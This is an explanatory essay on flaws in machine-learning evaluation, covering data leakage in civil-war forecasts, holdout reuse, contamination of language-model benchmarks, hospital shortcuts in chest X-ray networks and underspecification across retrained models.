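Having related samples on both sides of a split is one form of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers that had found leakage in a total of 294 studies across 17 fields, from radiology to computer security. The true number of affected studies is probably larger, because most of the 22 papers examined only the text of each study and not its code.

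Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from poor separation of training and test data: using no test set, filling in missing values or rebalancing classes before the split, using the test data to choose features, and leaving duplicates in the dataset. A fifth is using a feature that reveals the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure from records that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. The other three concern the choice of test data: testing on data from before the training period, testing on people who also appear in the training set, and testing on an unrepresentative sample. Counting the last of these as leakage uses the word broadly, because an unrepresentative test set can give a misleading score without any information about the test items reaching the model. That problem is better described as a distribution shift.

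Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies. Khang and colleagues describe DeepFam, which predicts a protein's functional family. It did well on proteins closely resembling those in its training data, but poorly on dissimilar members of the same families, and it gave confident wrong answers for functions absent from that data. A single average can hide such differences. In their invented example, method A gets 95% of easy items and 50% of hard ones right, while method B gets 99% and 60%. If nine-tenths of A's test items are easy and nine-tenths of B's are hard, A scores 90.5% and B only 63.9%, although B is better on both kinds. Reporting accuracy separately for test items that are more and less similar to the training data would reveal the difference.

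### How a forecast of civil war contained the answer

Kapoor and Narayanan also rechecked research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four contained leakage, while none of the other eight did.

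One of them, by Muchlinski and colleagues in 2016, compared a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, with three logistic regressions, each named after the researchers who had proposed it. It scored each model by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to one where it did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gives the results before and after correction.

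| Model | Method | Published AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon and Laitin | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Collier and Hoeffler | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Hegre and Sambanis | Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The error came from filling in missing data. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with a program that estimates each missing value from the other columns. They ran it on the training and test data together, and one of the columns it used was the outcome, war or peace. The program therefore gave each test case values typical of training cases with the same outcome, and the forest then used those values to predict the outcome.

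The leak helped the random forest more than the logistic regressions. The real values for farm exports as a share of a country's economy overlapped considerably between war and peace, but the filled-in values formed separate clusters. A random forest can learn that peace lies within a narrow band of values, while a logistic regression can only model risk as rising or falling steadily along a variable, so it could not fully use the bands.

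Kapoor and Narayanan isolated the effect by simulating 2,000 cases with one variable, whose average was one unit higher in war than in peace. Because the two groups overlap, the best possible rule is right about 69% of the time. If 95% of the values are missing, most cases have to be guessed, and true accuracy can reach only about 51%. But when the researchers deleted values and refilled them in the faulty way, measured accuracy rose with the share they deleted.

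Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leak by filling the gaps with a program that learned only from the training data. The corrected figure of 0.64 shows that the forest's advantage came from the leak. It is a poor guide to how well anyone can predict civil wars, because they do not recommend testing on data with 95% of the values missing. They add that nobody could have found any of the four errors by reading the papers, and they propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leakage whenever they publish such a model.

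### Using one test set many times

A developer can also leak test information into a model by repeatedly adjusting it in response to its test score, even if no test example enters the training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how large this effect can be when the data contain no real pattern to learn.

The training and held-out sets each contained 10,000 simulated examples, and each example had 10,000 noise variables and a label chosen by coin toss. No model can be expected to be right more than half the time on new data of this kind. An imaginary analyst kept only the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and an absolute value of at least 0.01 in each, the typical size of a chance correlation in samples this large. The model added up the values of up to 500 of these variables,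 reversing the sign of those that correlated negatively with the label, and predicted the label from the sign of the total. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

The figure follows from simple statistics. About one noise variable in twenty passes both checks by luck, which leaves roughly 500. Their held-out correlations average about 0.015, so each is almost useless alone. Adding them together shifts the total towards the right answer by 500 × 0.015, or about 7.5, while the total's standard deviation is √500, or about 22.4. A shift of a third of a standard deviation gives the right answer 63% of the time, but only on the examples that the analyst used to choose the variables.

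Cross-validation would not help if the analyst used the same data to check the variables and to score the final model. Dwork and colleagues put the held-out set behind a program called Thresholdout. When the analyst requests a score, the program compares the training and held-out results. If they are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of such cases. In the experiment this prevented the false 63%, and the analyst could still find a good model when 20 of the variables were related to the label. Thresholdout protects against overuse of a test set, but its guarantee covers only new data from the same source, so it does not protect against a shortcut.

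### Ratings that people chose to give

Even when a model has not seen the held-out items in training, its score on them may be a poor guide to its performance on the cases of interest. Nickel (2024), in *No free delivery service*, studied data that a social system produces by itself, such as film ratings. People choose which films to watch and rate, so popular films have many ratings and most others have few. But a developer may want to know how well a model predicts every user's opinion of every film.

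Nickel represents all these opinions as a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and assumes only that the table has a rank of at most k. So k numbers describe each user's tastes, k numbers describe each film's traits, and a rating is the sum of each taste times the matching trait. Suppose k is 2 and a user's only rating is a 4 for a film with traits (1, 1). Tastes of (4, 0) and (0, 4) fit that rating equally well, but for a second film with traits (1, 0), the first predicts a 4 and the second a 0.

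More generally, every user and film must belong to a group in which each user has rated at least k of the group's films and each film has ratings from at least k of its users. Nickel proves that if this condition fails, any estimate calculated from the data has zero probability of falling within any chosen margin of the model's true error over the whole table. This holds for cross-validation and for methods that reweight the data to correct for biased sampling.

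The proof assumes that the target is all user–film pairs, weighted equally. Its only assumption about people's opinions is the limit on rank, and it treats every table that fits the data as equally likely. Ratings can take any value and contain no noise, though Nickel also extends the argument to ratings within fixed limits. The assumption that the tables are equally likely is the easiest to dispute, because it gives bizarre tastes as much weight as ordinary ones, much as the observed emeralds fit grue and green equally well. A developer who can defend stronger assumptions about taste may be able to validate more. A developer who only wants to predict the ratings that people will choose to give can still use an ordinary held-out test.

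The problem is large under Nickel's assumptions. With figures matching Book-Crossing, a collection of book ratings, all users have enough ratings if the rank is 8, but only 11.3% do if it is 20 and 0.2% if it is 100. For MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings, he constructed 100 tables of rank 50 that all matched the known ratings almost exactly. On the missing ratings, the median difference between two tables was 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair. He argues that the same problem affects tests of whether language models can reason about facts in general, because people write about some facts far more than others.

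### Benchmarks that language models may have read

Language models learn largely from web text. Researchers test them with standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, which are often on the web too, along with the answers. A model may therefore have seen the questions in training, which researchers call contamination. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training text, so they look for contamination by writing new questions or altering old ones.

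Two well-known tests from 2024 used GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, researchers at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did little or no worse. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to do relatively worse on the new ones, which suggests that memorization explained part of the difference.

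In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple instead turned 100 of the old problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that had memorised only the final answer would fail these versions, but one that had learned the method would pass, even if it had learned the method from the original problem. Many models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. This larger drop is weaker evidence of memorising, since an irrelevant remark could also mislead a model that had never seen the original problem.

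Those models are now out of date. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested newer ones on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems came out. It found strong signs of contamination in scores on AIME 2024, an American school competition whose problems were already online. But the best models also did well on difficult new problems, so a model can have an inflated score and still be able to do the task.

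The same difficulty arises with programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model has to change the program's code to pass a set of tests. The projects are public, and so are their developers' fixes. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for signs of memorization. They gave models only a problem's description, without the code, and asked which file contained the fault. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified but 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Some of the gap may reflect general familiarity with famous projects, but that too would make the benchmark a poor guide to work on unfamiliar code.

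In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers stop using SWE-bench Verified, which it had published in 2024, for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these, faulty tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI also objected that models had trained on some of the problems and solutions, which it compared to showing students the questions and answers before an exam.

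Faulty tests and contamination push the score in opposite directions. The figures imply that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, had faulty tests. If those tests rejected correct solutions, a programmer who solved every task would score about 84%. To score much higher, a model would have to guess requirements that the problem description leaves out or remember the published fix. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more contamination instead of better programming.

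### Problems with no published answer

The best evidence that language models do more than recall answers is that AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics in 2026, as the LessWrong author djbinder describes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026).

No model could have copied these solutions from its training text, because nobody had published them. The models may have combined methods from their training text, as human mathematicians do with methods they have read about, but combining known methods to solve an open problem is different from recalling its answer.

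Contaminated benchmark scores are still unreliable despite these successes. A system that can prove new theorems may have already seen the fixes for a particular set of programming problems, and its score on those problems will then be too high. A list of solved problems also leaves out failed attempts, so readers cannot tell from it how often a system succeeds on a given kind of problem.

A skilled person or a proof-checking program can verify a mathematical proof step by step, and whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on what the system had read. A doctor can't check a model's prediction that a strain is resistant in this way, and so has to rely on the model's record with other strains. That record is informative only if those strains were new to the model.

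## Chest X-rays: models that recognised the hospital

Hospitals differ in their scanners, in how technicians position patients and in how ill those patients are. A network that can recognise the hospital from a radiograph can therefore use it to help predict the diagnosis. Putting all of a patient's images on one side of the split doesn't prevent this, because the test patients still come from the same hospitals as the training patients.

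Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much this matters. They collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Of the Mount Sinai radiographs, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled them also counted a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

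### A high score from the hospital alone

The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, and scored it by AUC, the measure used for the civil war forecasts. Here, AUC is how often the model ranks a radiograph with pneumonia above one without.

They also scored a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai radiograph above every NIH one. Its AUC on the two hospitals' combined test set was 0.861, because about 91% of the radiographs with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If we pick one radiograph with pneumonia and one without at random, the rule ranks them correctly 73% of the time. In another 25% of cases, both come from the same hospital and the rule ranks them equally. AUC counts each tie as half correct, which brings the total to about 86%.

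The table gives the network's AUC for each choice of training and test data.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Within each hospital, it was about as good as a network trained on that hospital alone. The extra score came from comparing patients across hospitals, which doesn't help a radiologist decide which of Mount Sinai's patients have pneumonia.

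In Indiana the same network scored 0.815, down from its internal score of 0.931. The drop was mainly due to an inflated internal score rather than a loss of skill, since 0.815 is close to the network's score within Mount Sinai and higher than the score of either single-hospital network in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana radiographs showed pneumonia.

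The 0.931 came from patients the network had never seen, so this is not overfitting in the usual sense. The network could easily have used the hospital as a shortcut. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95% of NIH test radiographs and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would probably not have removed the shortcut. Zech and colleagues divided NIH radiographs into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, although a deep network's features for one region also depend on the surrounding pixels.

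### Changing only where the cases came from

Hospitals differ in many ways, so these comparisons do not prove that unequal prevalence caused the inflated score. To isolate the effect of prevalence, the researchers built five artificial cohorts from the Mount Sinai and NIH data. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of the 20,000 had pneumonia. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out patients from that cohort and on the Indiana radiographs. The third column below, calculated from the prevalences, gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone.

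| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the hospital gave no information about the diagnosis, and the internal and external scores were almost the same. When prevalence was 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, the internal score rose and the external score fell. The best explanation is that the networks learned to recognise the hospital. The internal score rose whichever hospital had more cases, so the rise can't be because pneumonia was easier to see at one of them.

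The rise in the internal scores is well established, but the fall in the external scores is less certain. All five Indiana scores depend on the same 39 cases, and their confidence intervals overlap. Zech and colleagues tested whether each network did worse in Indiana than internally, but not whether the unbalanced networks did worse in Indiana than the balanced one. Still, a developer who chose the network with the highest held-out score, 0.899, would have picked the one with the lowest score in Indiana.

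### Hip fractures: matching the patients

Training and using a model in a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable radiographs taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

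*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of shortcut in 23,602 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai system, 3% of which showed a fracture. The image model had an AUC of 0.78, while a model that used only facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, reached 0.89.

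To test whether the image model was detecting fractures or these circumstances, the researchers matched each of the 207 test radiographs with a fracture to one without a fracture, from a patient whose recorded details were as similar as possible. If the match is good, those details no longer predict which radiograph has the fracture, and a model that relies on them alone should fall to 0.5.

With controls chosen at random, the AUC was 0.77. Matching on age and sex, the most common adjustment, lowered it only to 0.76 and would not have revealed the confounding. Adding body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. When the researchers also matched on the hospital variables, it fell to 0.52, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was no better than guessing.

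This does not mean that neural networks in general cannot detect hip fractures. Badgeley and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple. They shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the output to the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images. The scanner was the main source of that variation, so these steps were likely to preserve information about the scanner and lose a thin fracture line. They repeated the test on a model by Gale and colleagues, which first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept much more detail. Its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching.

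That second result is less conclusive than it looks, because fewer variables were available for matching Gale's patients. Matching can only balance recorded variables, and the largest public collections of radiographs leave out most details of the scanner and the hospital's procedures. For example, CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital, doesn't record which patients had a chest drain, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a separate network to find the drains and then discard the images for which the network's output was uncertain.

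Matching can also remove genuine evidence. Bones thin with age, and thin bones break more easily, so a model that detects thin bone on a radiograph is using a real cause of fractures. Matching on age would still take away part of that model's advantage.

### COVID-19: when each label has its own source

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly, as grass and sand did in the first version of the cow and camel example.

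DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took positive images from an online repository of 408 radiographs, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from the 112,120 NIH radiographs. For comparison, they built a second dataset with positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, though still from separate repositories.

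DeGrave and colleagues found that a network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images. They expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts, but a network trained on it did no better, with an AUC of 0.995 in internal testing and 0.70 on the first dataset. Different definitions of a positive case, by laboratory test or by visible signs in the lungs, did not explain the gap, which remained when the researchers relabelled the Spanish images to require visible signs.

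They then altered individual images, in one case replacing the left or right marker in a negative radiograph with one from a positive radiograph. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Nothing about the patient's lungs had changed, so this is direct evidence that the model used the marker, at least in that image.

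### Shortcuts that external validation can miss

External validation, which means testing a model on data from hospitals not used in its training, exposed the problem in both the pneumonia and COVID-19 models. This test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new hospital.

DeGrave and colleagues showed that some shortcuts would still work on external data. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. These networks kept AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on the other dataset. If men tested positive more often than women at both hospitals, a COVID-19 model could use sex as a shortcut at both, and this would raise its external validation score. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 models' performance came from signs of the disease, since about half was lost on external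 data and shared shortcuts could explain some of the rest. They did not measure how much shared shortcuts contributed, so "minority" is an inference.

Chest drains are a clearer example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many radiographs labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on cases with a drain and 0.770 on those without. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a model that relies on this shortcut could pass external validation at any of them. The shortcut fails in the emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis have no drain yet. Reporting the score separately for patients without drains would expose it, but only if someone suspects drains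 and has recorded which patients have them.

The external score can also change for reasons other than a shortcut. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH radiographs and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network's average AUC over the findings each site shared with NIH fell from 0.857 on NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 on NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. They attribute the rise to better labels in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on the diagnoses, whereas a program had extracted the NIH diagnoses from reports.

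AUC can also stay high while a model becomes useless in practice, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. To flag a patient, the model needs a threshold, and thresholds chosen at NIH worked badly elsewhere. At Stanford, the convolutional network still had an AUC above 0.82 for fluid in the lungs, but it flagged only 0.8% of the patients who had it (1 of 121), compared with 42.4% at NIH. External validation therefore has to check a model's decisions as well as its ranking.

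### Maps of what the model relied on

A saliency map colours each part of an image according to how strongly it affected the model's output. Developers often show one beside a prediction so that doctors can see if the model relied on the wrong part of the image. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted text markers, image corners and the diaphragm, which led them to the marker experiment. To check that the maps reflected what the model used, they replaced the 10% of pixels marked as most important, and this changed the output more than replacing random pixels did.

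The maps are much less useful for reassurance, because they show a cue's location without identifying the cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 dataset, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. These properties affect the whole image, including the lungs, so a model that relied on them could produce a map centred on the lungs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can also exploit cues that are not obvious to people, in which case a doctor would see nothing wrong even in an accurate map.

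Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could warn of individual errors. For 520 findings at Stanford, they checked whether the brightest point of a map made with Grad-CAM, a common method, fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. The point fell inside for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists asked to mark a single point placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time.

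They then measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest, and added this to an error detector that used the model's own confidence. It never improved the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, NIH predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong than others with similar confidence, while Hanoi predictions with more concentrated maps were more often right. Adding the measurement therefore made a detector tuned at NIH worse in Hanoi. This test concerned single predictions, so it doesn't contradict DeGrave and colleagues, who used many maps to find suspicious cues and then checked those cues by experiment.

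### Newer tests and current practice

Several newer methods test a model by changing the image and checking whether the answer changes as it should. The simplest is to cover the part of the image that matters. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a Spanish collection of chest radiographs with a box around the lungs blacked out. These networks still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. For all five conditions studied, networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. Part of this may be legitimate, since the heart and some signs of fluid lie outside the lung outline, and blacked-out images are unlike anything in the training data of the networks trained on full images. But the pneumonia result is hard to explain without a shortcut.

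Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single finding to a normal radiograph, then checked whether a model's predictions for other findings changed. Those predictions changed in all four models tested. In the less affected of the two large general-purpose models, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles, partly because the generator often enlarged the heart unintentionally. Training a model on both edited and real images improved its AUC on external data for five of six findings, but the model began to miss second findings, because each edited image had been given only one.

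*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, uses a simpler test. It replaces the radiograph with another patient's, taken from the same direction but with the opposite diagnosis. A model that ignores the image will give the same answer for both. But a model that relies only on whether a chest drain is visible will often change its answer correctly, so passing this test does not rule out a shortcut.

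Other methods test whether the numbers a network uses to represent an image reveal a patient's sex, age or race. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined more than 20 such detectors because none was reliable alone. In artificial data that contained no shortcut, three of the detectors reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of twelve detectors to agree eliminated these false alarms. Even when a detector correctly finds that a network encodes a patient's race, the network may not use it to make a diagnosis, as *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) points out.

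Medical AI studies often skip even external validation. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 review of AI in neurosurgery, reports that only 16.7% of studies on diseases of the brain's blood vessels tested their models on independent data. Only 4 of the 16 studies in *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Lymphovascular Space Invasion in Cervical Cancer* (2025) did so. When researchers do run this test, scores usually fall. All six models in the 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* did somewhat worse on external data, though six is a small sample. Regulators have begun to ask for more. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), the EU AI Act, World Health Organization guidelines and American oversight of medical devices all stress robustness.

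### When a marker is legitimate

One could reply that a prediction doesn't need to rest on causes. If a marker reliably goes with a disease, a model that uses it will be more accurate, just as the background rule was more accurate than the shape rule on photographs from the original source. Badgeley and colleagues accept this for a model that works without a doctor. They think such a model can benefit from patient and hospital variables whether or not anyone knows it is using them. DeGrave takes a similar view in an article by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021). If a model infers that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19, he says, the shortcut is not wrong in itself, but doctors would not expect it and could not see it.

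The reply is correct but incomplete, because a marker has to be more than stable to be useful. If the prevalence of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH never changed, the hospital would be a stable marker, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which Mount Sinai patients to treat. A chest drain is also a stable marker of a collapsed lung, but doctors insert it only after they have made the diagnosis. Markers such as the scanner can also be less stable than they seem, since a hospital can end the association by buying new equipment.

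Even a stable and informative marker can mislead a doctor who already knows what it indicates. Suppose 3% of patients have a hip fracture and a recent fall multiplies the odds by four, which raises the risk to 11%. A model finds no evidence in the bone for or against a fracture, but it detects the scanner that the hospital uses for patients who have fallen, and outputs a risk of 11%. The doctor assumes that this figure is based on the bone, multiplies the odds by four again for the fall, and arrives at 33%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake with their own data. Combining the image model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86.

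## Retraining the same model: equal scores, different behaviour on new data

The chest X-ray networks did worse at new hospitals because something was different there. How badly a network does in a new place can also depend on chance during training. Two networks trained with the same program on the same images may get the same held-out score but behave quite differently on data from elsewhere.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same models many times and found that versions with equal scores behaved differently on new data. They call this problem underspecification and argue that it is common in modern machine learning. Their simplest example does not use a neural network.

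### Two epidemics that start the same way

The standard textbook model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. An infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people therefore changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. With β = 0.4 and D = 5, that rate is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 per day. With β = 0.25 and D = 20, it is 0.25 − 0.05, which is also 0.2. In a city of a million people that starts with ten cases, both versions predict about 1,000 infected people after 23 days, differing by only two or three. Real case counts are much too noisy to show that difference. Both versions would score the same on held-out days, whether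 a forecaster chose those days at random or from the end of the 23.

Infections peak when each infected person infects only one other, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). Solving the equations for that moment gives the share of the population that is infected at the peak:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD

The product βD is the number of people each case infects at the start. It is 2 in the first version and 5 in the second, so infections peak at about 15% and 48% of the population. A city that planned its hospital beds from the first version could have three times as many patients as it expected.

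The two versions also predict different effects from a lockdown that halves β. In the first version, the growth rate falls to 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the epidemic stops growing. In the second, it falls to 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075, so infections still double about every nine days.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these same equations, so their model had exactly the right form. They fitted β and D to the early infections with gradient descent, a method that starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Different first guesses for D led to predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitted curves match the true early course of the epidemic, so this isn't overfitting, and the model has no spurious feature to rely on.

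Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. For practical purposes, early case counts identify the difference β − 1/D but not β or D separately. Counts from a hundred more cities at the same early stage would not help much. Other kinds of data would, and epidemiologists use measurements of how long patients carry the virus to estimate D, and data on how often people meet to estimate β. If doctors find that patients stay infectious for about five days, only the first version fits.

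### Fifty networks from one program

A neural network's weights start at random values, and training usually goes through the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both the starting values and the order. Developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also ran the final stage of training for BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, on ImageNet 30 times with different random choices. They tested all the copies on ImageNet photographs that a program had blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded, and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the copies' average accuracy and, in brackets, their standard deviation in percentage points.

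| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. Random selection of test images can't explain this, because with 50,000 images it would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. The copies differed in how they handled pixelation, and the ordinary test did not show this. For the degraded images shown here, D'Amour and colleagues could not establish any correlation between a copy's ordinary score and its stress test score.

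BiT's extra training data raised its accuracy on every test, but its copies still varied about 20 times as much on images with changed contrast as on unaltered ones. The increase was smaller on ObjectNet, where the spread was about twice that on comparable ImageNet photographs for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT.

Even on unaltered ImageNet photographs, two ResNet-50 copies with almost identical scores gave different answers 16% of the time. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51% of the images. A developer can measure disagreement without labels. Whenever two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, or about 25% on ObjectNet. The true error rate there was 74%, because the networks also agreed on many wrong answers. Agreement between networks is therefore only weak evidence that their answers are correct.

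### Genes, retinas and pronouns

Underspecification can also occur in models simpler than a large network, such as polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers often group these variants and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants from the groups.

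All 1,000 models predicted eye pressure about equally well in held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied much more among participants whom the researchers classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20), where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. A standard method of choosing representative variants did slightly better than random choice on the British test data but no better on the other group. A likely reason is that some chosen variants don't affect eye pressure themselves but accompany a variant that does, and that association can be weaker in people with different ancestry.

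The retinal experiment is closer to the hospital cases. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the final training stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the researchers tested the copies on a fifth. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Scores on the new camera were bound to be noisier because it supplied only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for this (p = 0.007).

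They also compared two of the copies in more detail. The two copies' predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well for the four familiar cameras, but differed markedly in this respect for the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have chosen between the copies from their held-out scores.

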